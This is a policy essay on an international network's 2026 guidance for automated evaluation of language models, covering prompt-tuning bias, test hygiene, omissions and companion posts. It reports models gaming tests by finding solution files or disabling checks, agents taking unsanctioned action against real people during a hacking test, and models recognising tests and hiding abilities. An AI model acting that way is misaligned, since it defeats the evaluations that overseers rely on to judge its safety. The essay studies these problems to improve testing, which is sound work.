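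Evaluators who overestimate a model have usually adjusted their prompts on the same questions they used for the final score. According to the guide, this is among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. Evaluators should instead divide the questions into three separate sets, using two to five to get a feel for how the model responds, 70–80% to compare prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

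In a hypothetical example, an evaluator splits a benchmark of 200 questions into four for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final evaluation. With an ordinary prompt, the model gets 40% of the tuning questions right. On the exploratory questions, it often refuses harmless requests and ignores the required format, so the evaluator writes 20 new prompts and tries them all on the tuning set.

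| Prompt and set | Questions | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, tuning set | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Best of the 20 new prompts, tuning set | 150 | 94 | 63% |
| The same new prompt, evaluation set | 46 | 25 | 54% |

The fair estimate is 54%. The 63% is too high because the evaluator picked the prompt with the best score, which it got partly through luck. If all 20 new prompts had a true success rate of 55% and their results varied independently, the best would score about 63% on 150 questions. The effect would be smaller in practice because every prompt is tested on the same easy and hard questions, which makes their results correlated.

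If the developer had promised to restrict any model that could answer more than half of these questions, the model would have appeared well below the limit with the ordinary prompt and just above it with the new one.

But the evaluation set is so small that the 95% interval around the 54% runs from about 40% to 68%, so neither conclusion is safe. The recommended split has this weakness when a benchmark has few questions. The members acknowledge in a footnote that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the size of the tuning set usually matters more. With 2,000 questions, the evaluator could still tune on 150 and keep about 1,850 for the final score, which would narrow the interval to roughly 52–57%.

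The evaluator should also record the prompts that didn't work. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell how many prompts the evaluator tried before reporting a result.

### Running and debugging a test

The members advise evaluators to begin with a few questions and check that everything works before they pay for a full run. Evaluators should also label each version of the test, keep complete logs of what the model received and produced, and record the exact model, its settings and the company that ran it. The company matters because several may offer the same model, and some run it in a compressed form or accept only shorter inputs, which can reduce its abilities. Comparing early results with the developer's own scores can reveal such a problem. A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

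Some high scores come from cheating. A model may look up the answers online, find a file with the solutions or disable the checks that its program is failing. Evaluators can cut off internet access, isolate the test environment and search the transcripts for signs of shortcuts. They should read at least some transcripts themselves, especially those of failures and strange answers. When there are too many to read, another model can scan them, but they should compare its findings with human judgements on a sample.

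Most of the guide's advice is ordinary good practice in software and statistics. A new evaluator would benefit from having it in one place, and a government that commissions a test could use it as a checklist. The members say it is still an open question whether versions of an evaluation that use fewer resources are good enough, and which steps evaluators should take first if they lack the resources for all of them.

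### What the guide leaves out

The guide covers only automated tests of language models, most of which measure capabilities. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) includes a short list of the exclusions. Each leaves out something that a risk assessor might need to know:

- Tests of agents show what a model can do when it uses tools and works through a long task by itself.
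- Safeguard testing, also called red-teaming, shows whether users can get round the protections.
- Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user.
- Human uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with the model than with, say, an internet search.
- Expert capability assessments show whether a model can do specialised work to a professional standard.
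- Open-world evaluations are a newer field that the guide mentions without defining.

The guide also does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. It refers readers to other publications for several of these subjects.

The invented company in the previous section estimated attacks on hospitals from four figures. Safeguard testing would supply one, a test of agents another, and uplift studies and expert judgement most of the rest. An evaluator could therefore follow the guide perfectly and have none of the four, although the members note that many of their recommendations also apply to tests of agents.

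The most pressing omission from the guidance is AI agents. UK AISI later disclosed that during a routine test of hacking abilities, agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The members had already chosen to focus their next guidance on agents.

The argument for starting with automated tests is practical. The members expect them to be among the first tests that new evaluators run, and they are cheap to repeat on many models. The American standards agency, NIST, made a similar argument for its draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that such tests cannot meet every objective but are particularly useful to organisations with little time, expertise or money.

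US CAISI released that draft on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network's eight points, and took comments until 31 March. The draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide refers to the draft throughout and has sections that correspond to the first two parts. It has no section on analysis and reporting, where someone would have to explain what a score means, although it does tell evaluators to include margins of error.

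### What remained of the six qualities

The joint statement had described a good risk assessment with six adjectives. The guide deals with a narrower activity, so some loss was inevitable.

| Quality in 2024 | What the July 2026 guide contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Records of methods, settings and discarded prompts | Survived |
| Reproducible | Version labels, saved code and complete logs | Survived, with more detail |
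| Actionable | A stated purpose for each test, but no risk tolerance or link to mitigation | Narrowed |
| Comprehensive | Good coverage of one ability, with advice to combine different kinds of test | Narrowed |
| Iterative | Repeated adjustment of prompts and repeated debugging | Narrowed to the test itself |
| Multistakeholder | A role for subject experts and human graders | Mostly disappeared |

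The guide retains the qualities that evaluators can achieve by keeping good records. The joint statement had only called for enough documentation to let others repeat an assessment, and the guide explains what to save.

"Iterative" changed the most in meaning. In 2024 it meant reassessing a system throughout its life, but in the guide it means repeating parts of a test until the test works properly. Evaluators can follow all of this advice without reassessing a model after they first test it.

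The guide still gives experts a role, but it gives none to the people a risk may affect. In the hospital example, it took an IT manager to point out that one attack on a shared supplier could close ten hospitals, a risk that better prompts or fuller logs would not have revealed.

The largest loss concerns the purpose of the whole exercise, so it doesn't appear in the table. The exercise was meant to compare a risk with what people are willing to tolerate, but the guide never explains how to do this. It mentions risk assessment in passing, as a reason to look at a model's worst results instead of its average.

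### The companion posts

Several members published posts on the questions left open in February, and these restore some of what the guide omits. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers whole AI systems, which include the filters, databases and tools that a company builds around a model. It gives an example of why a model's test scores may not be enough. A general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. The same model in a customer service system may invent a refund policy, and if it can act on its own, it may pay the wrong refund or falsely claim to have paid one.

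Evaluators should test a system under the conditions in which people will use it, with the same tools, filters and stored memory, while making sure the test cannot affect real customers. They should judge both the outcome and how the system reached it. Each step matters when a system has to follow a fixed procedure, but if it may choose its own steps, an evaluator who insists on a fixed sequence could fail a good result.

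The Singaporean institute also advises evaluators on how to decide whether a system is good enough. It recommends that they identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and retest until the developers have fixed them. Where no absolute limit is possible, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, with similar systems or with human performance, although a system can be safer than its predecessor and still be too dangerous to use. This advice comes closer to a risk tolerance than anything in the guide. The institute also wants evaluators to consider the likelihood and impact of each failure and to plan for monitoring after release, so its post has more in common with the joint statement than the guide does.

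Canada's ISED published an argument for sharing as much as possible about tests, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. It said evaluators should withhold instructions that could help someone make a weapon, successful methods of getting round safeguards, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. It also said evaluators should disclose any ties to the company whose model they tested.

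The Canadian post is clearer than the joint statement about when information can be withheld. The joint statement accepted commercial interests as a reason for secrecy without limiting them, but the post does not include them among its reasons. The post also says briefly that report templates are useful but have to be flexible enough for different kinds of evaluation.

The French institute, INESIA, wrote about evaluators with limited resources. According to UK AISI's summary, it advises them to begin with the decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what they do next. Evaluators can then start with a light test and look more closely only if it gives them a reason to. Mougan and colleagues, whom the guide cites on setting priorities, had suggested much the same order for tests of hacking ability. The French advice also returns to the idea of an actionable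 assessment, because a test that could not change anyone's decision is probably not worth running.

The Canadian post lists a fourth contribution, from the Safety Unit of the EU AI Office. No public copy has turned up, and UK AISI's July account of the series mentions only the other three. The Canadian post refers readers to the EU contribution on the question of which opportunities or risks an evaluation is testing for, so it may be the members' answer to the question about risk models, which none of the other posts addresses directly. The EU AI Office would be the natural author, since it supervises risk assessments under EU law.

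### When a model suspects a test

Even an evaluator who follows all this advice may get a misleading result if the model recognises the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by experts from many countries, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

The members acknowledge in the guide that a model may behave differently when something in the question suggests a test, and that such clues are unlikely to appear in ordinary use. If the model writes that it suspects a test, evaluators should report this and discuss how it affects their results. A model may also notice a test without saying so, and the members describe measuring this unspoken awareness as an open line of research.

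Models that hide abilities during tests can have a large effect on a safety decision. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous ability, and a test detects it in 90% of the models that have it and never flags a harmless one. A model that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and hide their ability, that chance rises to 12%, but evaluators still see the same passing result. They might be able to estimate how often models hide an ability, but not from that result alone.

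Successes are more informative than failures, because a model that solves a hard problem without cheating has shown that it can, even if it suspected it was being tested. Tests of how a model tends to behave are more vulnerable to this suspicion, because a model might behave well because it suspects a test.

### Measurement first, or a question dropped?

The members may have moved from risk assessment to testing guidance simply because governments need sound measurements before they can set limits. The elicitation example produced scores of 40%, 54% and 63% for the same model. A government that set a limit of 50% without specifying how to measure it would not know which models it was restricting. Better methods give governments more reliable results to debate, and ten governments whose policies are diverging can agree more easily on how to divide a set of questions than on how many deaths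 are tolerable.

The tools for the next step are also immature. *A call for better risk modelling*, a post on an AI safety forum, notes that many serious AI risks lack a widely accepted risk model and that most existing models are open to harsh criticism. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation, by contrast, routinely estimate the probability of accidents, trace how combinations of faults could cause them, and use standard units of risk. The Network could reasonably have decided that AI was not ready for such methods.

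But *A call for better risk modelling* also argues that risk models should inform the design of evaluations and that they make it possible to set sensible thresholds, which is a reason not to leave them until later. An institute that hasn't worked out how a model could cause harm may spend years precisely measuring the wrong ability. In the hospital example, even a perfectly certain test score would barely have narrowed the estimate of attacks.

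The members also seem to have set aside the question of how much risk is acceptable. They have promised more guidance on testing, but no public plan commits them to return to that question. The purpose they give for their work has changed too. In the guide, they say that businesses and governments need good evaluators "to assess how to best adopt AI", which assumes that both will adopt it.

This change fits US CAISI's stated aims of promoting innovation and American values and countering authoritarian influence. In its February 2026 release, NIST linked these aims to the government's AI Action Plan and promised that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" and for high scientific standards in the Network. The release mentions the security of AI systems but does not use the words "risk" or "safety".

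The American account makes it harder to see the guide as the first half of a plan to agree on acceptable risks, because the United States, one of the most influential members, did not list such an agreement among its aims. That doesn't prove that the United States steered the Network away from risk. The UK was coordinating the group by then, and British and other officials had their own reasons to prefer work everyone could agree on.

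Better measurement was useful regardless, but there is little evidence that the members deliberately planned to improve it before discussing risk tolerance. They could have done both at once, as the EU did when it required companies to meet evaluation standards and set their own limits on risk. The EU therefore continued to address what level of risk was acceptable, while the Network's publications moved away from that question.
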